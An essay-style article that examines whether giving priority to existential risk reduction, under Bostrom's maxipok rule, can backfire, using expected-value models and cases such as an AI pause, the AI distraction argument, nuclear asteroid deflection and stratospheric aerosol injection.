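# Whether giving priority to existential risk reduction can backfire in near-term decisions

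## Existential risk, the maxipok rule and three kinds of backfire

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, and existential risk is the chance of one. Over the past two decades, some philosophers have argued that reducing this risk matters more than almost anything else a person trying to do good could work on. Nick Bostrom gave the view its best-known short form in a rule he called maxipok: those pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Critics reply that acting on this priority may seriously harm people alive now or the future it is meant to protect. Much of the dispute concerns near-term catastrophes, meaning disasters in the coming years or decades that kill very many people but from which humanity could recover.

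If a government could delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, by one year, the extra safety research would slightly lower the chance that the AI kills everyone. But Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million deaths a year, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure much of what causes them. Under maxipok, the delay is right if it lowers existential risk at all, but someone concerned for people alive today would first want to know how much it lowers the risk.

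Bostrom uses a very simple model to estimate whether launching advanced AI would benefit people alive today. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI-driven medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching now has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still gives a higher life expectancy than never launching whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. When the model assumes that safety improves with waiting, some delay is often better, but usually less than ten years. These results assume a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that many existing people care about later generations, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want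 a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took the risk. So even if launching soon gives existing people more expected years of life, concern for them need not favour it.

### The argument for maxipok

The case for the rule relies on expected value, the sum of the values of possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people has the same expected value as saving a thousand for certain. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) combined this reasoning with astronomy. His argument has the following premises.

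1. The future could hold an enormous number of worthwhile lives. Bostrom counts 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and allows ten billion people around each. Every second of delay in settling it then forgoes more than ten trillion lives.
2. Those lives count as ours do. Value adds up across people, and the date at which someone lives makes no difference to it. (Bostrom thinks the argument survives some weakening of both claims.)
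3. Never reaching that future is far worse than reaching it late. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades.
4. What people do now can change the probability of getting there.
5. One ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.

The third premise reverses the conclusion of the first two, which alone imply that a utilitarian should speed up technology because each second of delay loses so much value. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the whole future, and a hundredth of a billion years is ten million years. Bostrom concludes that a reduction of that size would justify a delay of more than ten million years, and that for standard utilitarians reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four".

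Bostrom did not extend this conclusion to every ethical view. For a person-affecting utilitarian who expects nobody alive in 2003 to live to see the universe settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion of them. Bostrom put that loss in the same broad class as world poverty and disease, which are very important but don't dominate everything else. If some living people might survive long enough to benefit, they have a reason to want speed as well as safety. The 2026 paper on superintelligence develops this branch of the 2003 argument, and the two papers' advice sounds opposed mainly because it is based on the interests of different people.

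Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* stated maxipok for anyone acting from impersonal concern, and it showed that the argument does not need space travel. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living a century. That gives 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2, or 10^16 future lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10^−6 × 10^−2, or 10^−8. Cutting existential risk by that much is then worth

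10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives,

or 100 million. Häggström recalls writing in a 2016 book that he was "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this result literally.

The figure of 100 million lives is an expected value. In all but one of every hundred million cases, the measure makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The figure is also proportional to the number of future lives, which philosophers dispute. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) lists scenarios ranging from 10^14 future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds live across the Milky Way. With 10^14 future lives, the same reduction in risk would save one million lives in expectation.

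Even if all 62 million deaths count against delaying superintelligence by a year, 10^16 future lives outweigh them once the delay lowers existential risk by about six-tenths of a millionth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small, so in practice a follower of the rule has to judge whether the delay raises or lowers the risk. If it raises the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point, the expected loss is 100 million lives.

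In the 2013 paper, Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, useful for setting priorities, and said that preventing existential catastrophe is clearly not the only moral end. The rule's wording also limits it to the pursuit of the impartial good. Someone can therefore follow maxipok when giving money away and still hold that promises, or people's rights not to be killed, limit what anyone may do to reduce existential risk.

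Strong longtermism is a broader thesis than the priority of existential risk reduction, though people often conflate the two. Greaves and MacAskill define it as the view that what matters most about present actions is how they affect the far future. One version concerns how good our options are, and another concerns what we ought to do. Both allow for far-future benefits other than avoiding existential catastrophe. Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They argue that the best spending on the far future has an expected benefit many times higher.

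They also limit their comparison to far-future benefits attainable "without net near-future harm", and part of their proof works only after they remove the options that do such harm. They call this restriction innocuous, and it probably is for a decision about how to spend money. But even if their comparison is right, it shows only that money does more good when spent on existential risk reduction than on bednets, and leaves open whether reducing that risk could justify exposing living people to a catastrophe.

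### Three ways to backfire

A few symbols help to keep the cases apart. Let s be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, V the value of the future if it does, and N the expected number of near-term deaths. A measure can change all three, and its effect on expected value is

Δs × V + s′ × ΔV − ΔN,

where Δ marks a change and s′ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe once the measure is in place. The first two terms follow a formula in MacAskill and Assadi (2026), *Beyond Existential Risk*; the last sets near-term deaths apart. A measure meant to lower existential risk backfires if it makes any of the three terms negative. Bostrom's list of ways in which a pause on AI could go wrong has examples of each.

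The measure may raise existential risk. A pause might drive the work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trains large models, so that AI capabilities leap suddenly and more dangerously when the pause ends. Bostrom also fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. If humanity cannot fulfil most of its potential without superintelligence, such a ban would itself be an existential catastrophe under the second half of the definition, even if nobody died. No defender of maxipok would stand by a measure with these results, because it would fail by the rule's own standard.

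A measure may also lower existential risk but raise near-term catastrophic harm. During a pause in AI development, for example, the world remains exposed to existing AI and to other dangers, such as new bioweapons, that more advanced AI could have helped counter.

The last possibility is that humanity becomes more likely to survive but has a worse future. Enforcing a pause might require a strong system of control, which might outlast the danger. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes all later civilisation 5% worse.

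A defender of maxipok may well refuse to call the near-term case a backfire. Suppose a measure leads to a disaster that kills a million people but also cuts existential risk by one percentage point. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the cut is worth 10^14 lives, a hundred million times the loss. The defender has already counted the million deaths, as ΔN, and the measure still comes out ahead. Health officials reason similarly when they approve a vaccine that will kill a few recipients, and few people would say the vaccination programme has backfired because of those deaths.

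The comparison with a vaccine is fair up to a point, but the people who bear a vaccine's risk are mostly the people it protects, and officials can count the cases it prevents. Here most of the beneficiaries do not exist yet, and nobody will ever observe the percentage-point change in the chance of survival. On a person-affecting view, most of the 10^14 lives do not count, so a million deaths must be weighed against a better chance of survival for people now alive. Someone who believes in rights may accept the whole calculation and still deny that it settles what one may do to people who never agreed. The defence also works only if Δs is positive, which is hard to be sure of because a large disaster could itself leave humanity more fragile. In the near-term case, "backfire" therefore means that more people die soon, whether or not the choice was wrong.

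### Diversion and the distraction argument

A more common complaint is that work on existential risk uses up money, talent and attention that present problems need. This is an opportunity cost, which every good cause has, and it is different from backfiring. If a donor gives $4,000 to AI safety research instead of bednets, a person whom the nets would have saved may die, but the research did not cause the malaria. Whether diversion counts as harm depends largely on the baseline. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a status quo in which the money is simply wasted, and on that baseline diversion does no harm. Compared with what the donor would otherwise have done, it can lead to a death.

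The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes a similar distinction within AI policy. Some remedies work against each other. For example, racing to stop a hostile country from winning makes it more likely that somebody builds an uncontrollable AI. Efforts to address everyday harms and existential risks do not conflict in this way, though they may draw on the same limited resources.

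In the AI debate the complaint has a name, the distraction argument. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, summarise it as the claim that a focus on improbable, enormous risks takes finite talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised groups, so that justice for those groups keeps being put off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the version common in the press:

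- Premise 1: Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they advocate self-regulation; it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to aim legislation at future systems.
- Premise 2: If such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
- Conclusion: Talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

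The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 level, but they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they are in most industries, though tobacco and energy companies typically used their influence to play risks down. On legislation, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. They dispute Premise 2 on the grounds that attention is not always zero-sum, and cite search trends and continued funding for AI ethics groups as signs that interest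 in present harms held steady or grew. They grant that some trade-offs are possible, since work such as removing bias from training data may do nothing about existential risk.

The seven authors find the argument largely unsupported, and they seem right about causation, since its proponents have mostly asserted the causal link without demonstrating it. The rebuttal is weaker because one author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause on AI, and because its evidence on legislation is out of date. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models in 2025, a year after vetoing an earlier bill.

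The best experimental test is in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, or how large their impact would be.

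The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the change in those ratings relative to the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First tested | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
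|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The −0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. It was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. The evidence for the increases is no stronger, except for the +0.18. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

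This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people less concerned about deepfakes or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because a participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a foundation or ministry that spends money on one risk cannot spend it on another. Participants also saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is little exposure compared with years of coverage.

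The only evidence about institutions comes from trends. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the sorting method, which put each paper in a single category and by definition counted work mainly about discrimination as ethics. The growth also doesn't show that safety research came at the expense of ethics, because the total number of papers nearly tripled and most of them concern neither subject.

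Silva and Oduro's evidence on company policy is more telling. The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers share a focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no threshold at which discriminatory harm would require the company to act. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA and Cohere. A developer could add such a threshold without removing any others, so the omission seems to reflect a choice about what counts as safety more than a shortage of resources.

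## When the rule accepts a near-term catastrophe

A government that builds a defence against a danger to all of humanity might alarm rival states enough to make war slightly more likely. Whether maxipok supports the defence depends on how much it reduces the danger, how much it raises the probability of war, and what the war might lead to. We can compare these effects in a small model, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured for any real policy.

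### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a measure cuts the direct risk of existential catastrophe by d but raises the probability of a near-term catastrophe by e. The near-term catastrophe would kill N people and, with probability c, lead to an existential one, perhaps because the survivors keep fighting or never rebuild.

The measure removes d of existential risk and puts back c × e. Maxipok therefore favours it if

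d > ce.

Expected value also counts the N deaths. If the measure leaves V, the value of the future, unchanged, expected value favours it if

(d − ce)V > eN.

Dividing both sides by eV gives

d/e > c + N/V.

The left side is the existential risk removed for each unit of near-term risk added. On the right side, N cannot exceed the eight billion people now alive, so with V at 10^16, N/V is always below one in a million. For a disaster that kills 100 million people, it is one in a hundred million. Unless c is about as small, the size of N makes no practical difference to the decision, and the expected-value test becomes the same as maxipok's.

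Suppose d is one in a million, e is 0.1%, N is 100 million and c is 0.05%. The measure then removes 10^−6 of existential risk but adds ce, which is 5 × 10^−7. Existential risk falls by 5 × 10^−7 overall, so maxipok favours the measure. The measure also causes 100,000 expected deaths (0.1% of 100 million), so it raises expected value only if V is greater than 100,000 ÷ (5 × 10^−7), which is 2 × 10^11 lives.

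| Lives counted | V | Expected lives saved, (d − ce)V | Expected near-term deaths, eN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | 8 × 10^9 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Break-even | 2 × 10^11 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lowest scenario | 10^14 | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Bostrom's figure for the Earth alone | 10^16 | 5 billion | 100,000 |

Someone who counts only existing people should reject the measure, because it loses 25 lives for each one it saves, but someone who accepts Bostrom's figure should approve it, because the benefit outweighs the loss by 50,000 to one. The ratio would still be 1,000 to one if the disaster killed five billion people and c stayed the same.

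But c would change, because a disaster that kills five billion people is surely more likely to end in extinction or permanent collapse than one that kills 100 million. Under maxipok, near-term deaths matter only through this effect on c.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and a hope that humans will become something greater. They say it could recommend sacrificing a billion living people for an infinitesimal improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future, and they doubt that any diverse group of citizens would consider such a trade. In the model, e is 1 and N is a billion for this sacrifice. If c is zero and V is 10^16, the sacrifice passes the test once d exceeds one in ten million, so their claim is arithmetically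 correct.

A defender of maxipok can answer that c would be well above zero. If killing a billion people had even a 1% chance of leading to existential catastrophe, the measure would have to cut direct risk by more than one percentage point to be accepted, which is far from infinitesimal. If so, it is hard to imagine a real proposal of this kind that the rule would accept. But this doesn't meet the moral objection, because the rule would still protect the billion people only as long as their deaths would endanger the future.

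The value of c can also reverse maxipok's verdict. If c in the worked example rises from 0.05% to 0.2% and nothing else changes, ce becomes two in a million, twice d, and the measure increases existential risk by one in a million. With V at 10^16, the expected loss is ten billion lives, on top of the 100,000 near-term deaths. The measure reduces existential risk only if c is below d/e, which is 0.1% here, so anyone who approves it on maxipok's grounds has to believe that c is below that threshold. A large V doesn't help them decide, because it multiplies the loss as well as the gain.

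### Errors of sign and selection

So far the model has treated d as known. In practice d is an estimate, and even its sign may be wrong, as Bostrom fears in the case of a pause on AI. Let w be the chance that the measure raises direct existential risk by d instead of cutting it. The expected cut is then

(1 − w)d − wd = (1 − 2w)d.

When w is 0.4, only a fifth of d remains, or 2 × 10^−7. The side effect ce is 5 × 10^−7, so existential risk rises by 3 × 10^−7, reversing the result of the first example. The break-even value of w is 0.25, so an analyst who is 70% sure that the measure works in the intended direction should reject it.

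This conflicts with some advice from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. Ord thinks it is fairly unusual for safety measures to do net harm. When a measure leads people to take more risks, he says, the extra risk normally cancels only part of the protection. He would judge a measure on the balance of probabilities and would not drop it just because a sceptic can describe a way it could go wrong. He is probably right that w is small for something like disease surveillance. But "more likely than not to help" is too weak a test for a measure with a known side effect. At w = 0.3, the measure in the example passes Ord's test but still raises existential risk.

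A second kind of error comes from choosing among many measures. A foundation usually compares dozens of proposals and funds the one with the largest estimated benefit. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that the chosen option will tend to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be one that is too high. In their illustration (reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options the average would be about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5.

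In the model, someone who picks the measure with the largest estimated d − ce will tend to pick one whose d is overestimated and whose c or e is underestimated. They will therefore tend to overestimate its benefits and underestimate its side effects.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, as the statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes, is hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This treats the candidate measures as members of a group and pulls each estimate towards what is typical of the group. In the simplest version the true effects scatter around zero with variance τ², the errors have variance σ², and the best guess at a true effect is the estimate multiplied by

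τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

If errors are as large as the real differences between measures, the factor is one half. Halving d in the first example makes it equal to ce, which removes the whole gain in safety but none of the 100,000 expected deaths.

A defender of maxipok may reply that V is so large that even a heavily reduced d is worth more than any near-term benefit. This works when the measure has no side effect on existential risk, because multiplying d by one half or one hundredth leaves it positive. If there is a ce to subtract, the result can become negative. It is also hard to know how much to reduce d, because nobody can check past estimates of such small changes against results, the way a company can check its profit forecasts.

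### Flawed arguments about small probabilities

The analysis behind an estimate can also be mistaken, which matters most when the estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

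P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

The experts' chance of error may well be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, make dosing errors about 1–2% of the time. A correct calculation can also rest on a bad model. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers overlooked the contribution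 of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 analysis estimated that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had a less than two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter". The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a real flaw. The Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, at under one in a trillion per year, so the episode is evidence that experts can miss a flaw, but not that the collider was dangerous.

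The same reasoning applies to the side effect in the first example. At 5 × 10^−7, ce is so small that the risk from a flaw in the argument behind it could be larger. Suppose, using the numbers from Ord and colleagues' example, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the measure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This adds one in a million to the side effect, which is now about 1.5 in a million and outweighs d.

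Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty is more likely to raise than lower an estimate close to zero, because practically any other value is higher. This applies to ce, but also to the danger that the measure is meant to reduce, which may be greater than the official figure. If so, d may be greater too, so the argument gives no general reason to do nothing. It does cast doubt on whether the estimates are precise enough for the decision, since an analyst who cannot rule out an error of one in a million in either direction cannot tell whether d exceeds ce.

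Another objection is that accepting the argument would mean ruling out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so dropping it and holding it seem equally risky, and the risks cancel out. A programme that might provoke a war has a plausible way of doing harm, so there is no reason to expect its risks to cancel out in the same way. They recommend independent checks, because if two unrelated arguments both give a low estimate of the risk, both would have to be wrong for the danger to be real. One such check is a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger.

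### How far anyone can know c

In the worked example, existential risk falls if c is 0.05% and rises if c is 0.2%. Anyone applying the model would have to know which value is closer to the truth for a kind of disaster that may never have happened.

Ord tries to bring such disasters into the calculation with the concept of a risk factor, something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe without being one. A great-power war might do this by wrecking international cooperation and speeding up work on dangerous weapons. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk, which he puts at one in six. That would be a reduction of at most about 1.7 percentage points.

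This guess implies a value for c, because the risk that such wars contribute equals the probability of a war multiplied by c. If the chance of a great-power war this century is one in three, c is about 5%. If a war is certain, c is still 1.7%. With c at 5%, a measure that raises the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points is worth taking only if it cuts direct existential risk by more than 50 in a million, 50 times the cut in the example. Ord's figures are personal judgements, and he offers the tenth as an upper figure. Still, a follower of maxipok who accepts anything close to them has a strong reason to prevent great-power wars, even without counting the people they would kill.

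Cremer and Kemp think nobody understands societies or the Earth system well enough to draw the distinctions this reasoning needs, between existential and catastrophic risks and between direct risks and risk factors. Economists struggle to forecast a country's output a year ahead, and historians have not settled whether a single global catastrophe could change humanity's course. Cremer and Kemp also think that sorting hazards by whether each could kill everyone favours speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change, because people can tell a more complete story about an imagined danger. They would ask instead how much an event raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world at the time.

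That is a better question, but answering it still requires an estimate of c. Their doubts are a reason to distrust any particular value, and they don't remove the need for one. Nor does ignorance about c leave the decision where it was. Because the model multiplies c by e, what matters is the average of the values c might take. Someone who is 90% confident that c is 0.05%, but allows a 10% chance that it is 2%, should use 0.245%, which is well above the dividing line. A few high possibilities can outweigh many low ones. (Some disasters might lower existential risk by prompting precautions, which would make c negative.)

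Nuclear war shows how wide the range is. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), a journal article, calls it a global catastrophic risk but firmly denies that it is an existential one. It also describes the consequences as highly uncertain, since nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, could kill more people than blast, radiation and fallout. If the consequences are that uncertain, it is hard to be sure that c is exactly zero. Under the formula in *Probing the Improbable*, even an argument that something is impossible has some probability of being wrong.

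### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

A nuclear explosion near an asteroid could push it off a collision course with the Earth, but keeping explosives ready might make nuclear war more likely. This added danger is a response risk, meaning a risk created by a measure against another risk. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) is the first full-length study of whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. In risk-risk tradeoff analysis, one estimates how much an action lowers one risk and raises another, and supports the action only if the reduction is larger than the increase.

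Baum concludes that nuclear explosives may be necessary only for deflecting the largest and most imminent asteroid collisions, which are very rare. One alternative is to crash a spacecraft into the asteroid, as NASA did in 2022 to change the path of Dimorphos, which is 160 metres wide. According to Koplow (2024), in *Planetary Defense*, this method works only on objects up to a few hundred metres across, and only with plenty of warning. Nuclear explosives might also fail. Nobody has tried one on an asteroid, and Palmer (2025) reports that a test in space would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and may never happen. In the model, the rarity of these collisions and the chance of failure both make d smaller.

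The effect on war is much harder to estimate. A deflection programme could give nuclear states a reason to keep their arsenals, and Koplow says opponents of abolishing nuclear weapons already use asteroids as an argument. Nuclear weapons make wars more destructive but may also deter states from starting them, so it is unclear whether disarmament would make the world safer. Baum could not determine whether the programme would increase or decrease the risk of violent conflict, so even the sign of e is uncertain, and the study reaches no firm conclusion about the trade-off. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he directs, Baum judges with low confidence that nuclear deflection would tend to raise risk overall.

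Rough figures show why it is hard to be confident. Baum (2015), in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, estimates that impacts threatening all of civilisation happen about once every 100,000 years, and nuclear wars between once a century and once every thousand years. He expects similar consequences from both, with huge explosions followed by severe global cooling. If the consequences are the same, N and c are equal on both sides and cancel out. A perfect deflection programme would remove a 0.1% chance of impact per century, so it would reduce risk only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 0.1 percentage points. At one war every thousand years, the chance per century is about 10%. Increasing that chance by a hundredth would cancel the benefit, and no known method could detect so small a change.

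Someone concerned only with extinction would look at larger and rarer objects. *The Worst Case* (Marks, 2022) cites an estimate that the chance of an extinction-size impact in the next century is one in a million, so even a perfect programme could not make d larger than that. An increase in the chance of nuclear war of 0.2 percentage points would cancel that maximum gain if c is 0.05%, as would an increase of 0.01 points if c is 1%.

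Marks, a philosopher, nevertheless argues for keeping nuclear explosives ready to launch. He notes that an object about ten kilometres across, the size of the one that wiped out the dinosaurs, might go undetected until it was as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. It could then reach the Earth in less than a year, too soon for anyone to build a defence from scratch. He also thinks there is little to gain by waiting for a safer technology, because anything that can move such an object could serve as a weapon. Even a peaceful deflection might shift the point of impact from one country to another along the way.

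Marks relies on Jason Matheny's calculation that a $20 billion detection and deflection system would save a year of life for about $4,000, even if humanity lasts only another thousand years. This is cheap, but the figure leaves out any increased risk of war. Marks takes that risk seriously, though he never compares its probability with the one in a million. He stresses that an impact could come at any time, however low its average frequency, but so could a nuclear war, which is far more frequent on Baum's figures.

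His claim about safer technologies also looks too strong. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis from the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, argues that asteroids make poor weapons ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body) because hitting a small target is harder than making an asteroid miss the Earth, and because the asteroid would take months to arrive, giving others time to deflect it again. Non-nuclear deflection therefore seems less open to misuse than Marks supposes, which strengthens the case for developing it. Ord has instead suggested that nuclear explosions might be the best method because they are too crude to aim an asteroid at a particular country, but a nuclear explosive could be used to destroy a city directly.

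The design of a programme could greatly affect e. In the 2015 article, Baum said that a stockpile would not be worth having if it halted disarmament, but that 10 or 20 devices might be acceptable if several rival countries shared control and all had to agree before using them. By 2021, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his paper *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions*, he thought that a stockpile would conflict with disarmament only in later decades, once the world had far fewer nuclear weapons.

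The 2021 paper also describes how better asteroid detection would lower both risks. It gives more time to deflect a dangerous object, and it lets astronomers warn armed forces about harmless ones. Without a warning, a government may mistake an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for an attack and retaliate. Baum found seven past events that could have led to such a mistake. In one, in 2018, an object released 173 kilotons of energy above the Bering Sea, and the US military assessed it as a possible nuclear explosion. In the model, d is positive and e is negative for better detection, so it is worthwhile whatever the sizes of N and V, unless its other costs are high.

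### Remedies that become dangerous when they stop

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Cremer and Kemp note that it doesn't appear to threaten a global catastrophe directly. But the particles fall out of the atmosphere and have to be replaced continually. If a nuclear war, solar flare or volcanic eruption disabled the system for a long period, the warming it had masked would return rapidly. Climate researchers call this termination shock, and it would be worse if the particles had masked more warming.

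Nuclear deflection might make a war more likely, whereas aerosol injection could make a war harder to recover from, which in the model raises c for a disaster that might happen anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance per century of a nuclear war that stops the injections, and that the resulting termination shock adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the war leads to an existential catastrophe. Existential risk then rises by ten in a million, ten times the benefit in the worked example. The injections could remove an even larger climate risk, and spare aircraft or several independent operators would make a long interruption less likely. An assessment that examined climate change and nuclear war separately would miss the increase, because it arises only when the two occur together.

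## Whether the future is valuable enough to override present deaths

The measure in the worked example breaks even when the future is worth 2 × 10^11 lives. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 is far above that, but it depends on humanity lasting as long as the Earth stays habitable. If every century brings another chance of extinction, humanity will probably not last that long, and saving it from one danger only preserves it until the next.

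### How recurring risk shrinks the future

Ord built a simple model of this problem, and Thomas Adamczewski explained it at greater length. The philosopher David Thorstad used the model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) to argue that high existential risk can make efforts to reduce that risk less valuable.

The model assumes that each century humanity survives is worth v and that each carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)^2 of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

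v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If humanity were certain to survive this century, every term would lose one factor of (1 − r), and the total would rise by v, to v/r. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth v, the value of one century, and removing a fraction f of it is worth fv, whatever r is. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% does as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel out.

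In this model, V, the value of the future if humanity survives this century, is v/r. The measure in the worked example cuts risk by a fixed amount, d, so it is worth d × v/r. Suppose v is 10^10 lives, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use for the Earth. If r is 20%, V is 5 × 10^10, and the measure saves 25,000 expected lives but loses 100,000. If r is 0.1%, V is 10^13, and the measure saves five million. It saves more lives than it loses only if the risk is below 5% per century. Ord's estimate for this century is one in six, so anyone who accepts it and expects the risk to stay that high should reject the measure.

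The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it. Having children can partly or fully make up for the risk of one's own death, but not for the risk that everyone dies.

With a billion lives per century and a risk of 20% per century, the model gives a V of 5 × 10^9, so cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 50 lives instead of the 100 million in Bostrom's best-known estimate. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls Bostrom's claim misleading, though not strictly false, because it treats the risk over a billion years as a single quantity that people today can reduce. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk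 below about two in a million per century, a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. People alive now can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but probably not the risk a million centuries from now.

Thorstad applies the same correction to a much-cited estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Using the highest of their three estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe, they found that spending $250 billion to cut that risk by 1% would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes and assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century. The cost per year of life then rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health work.

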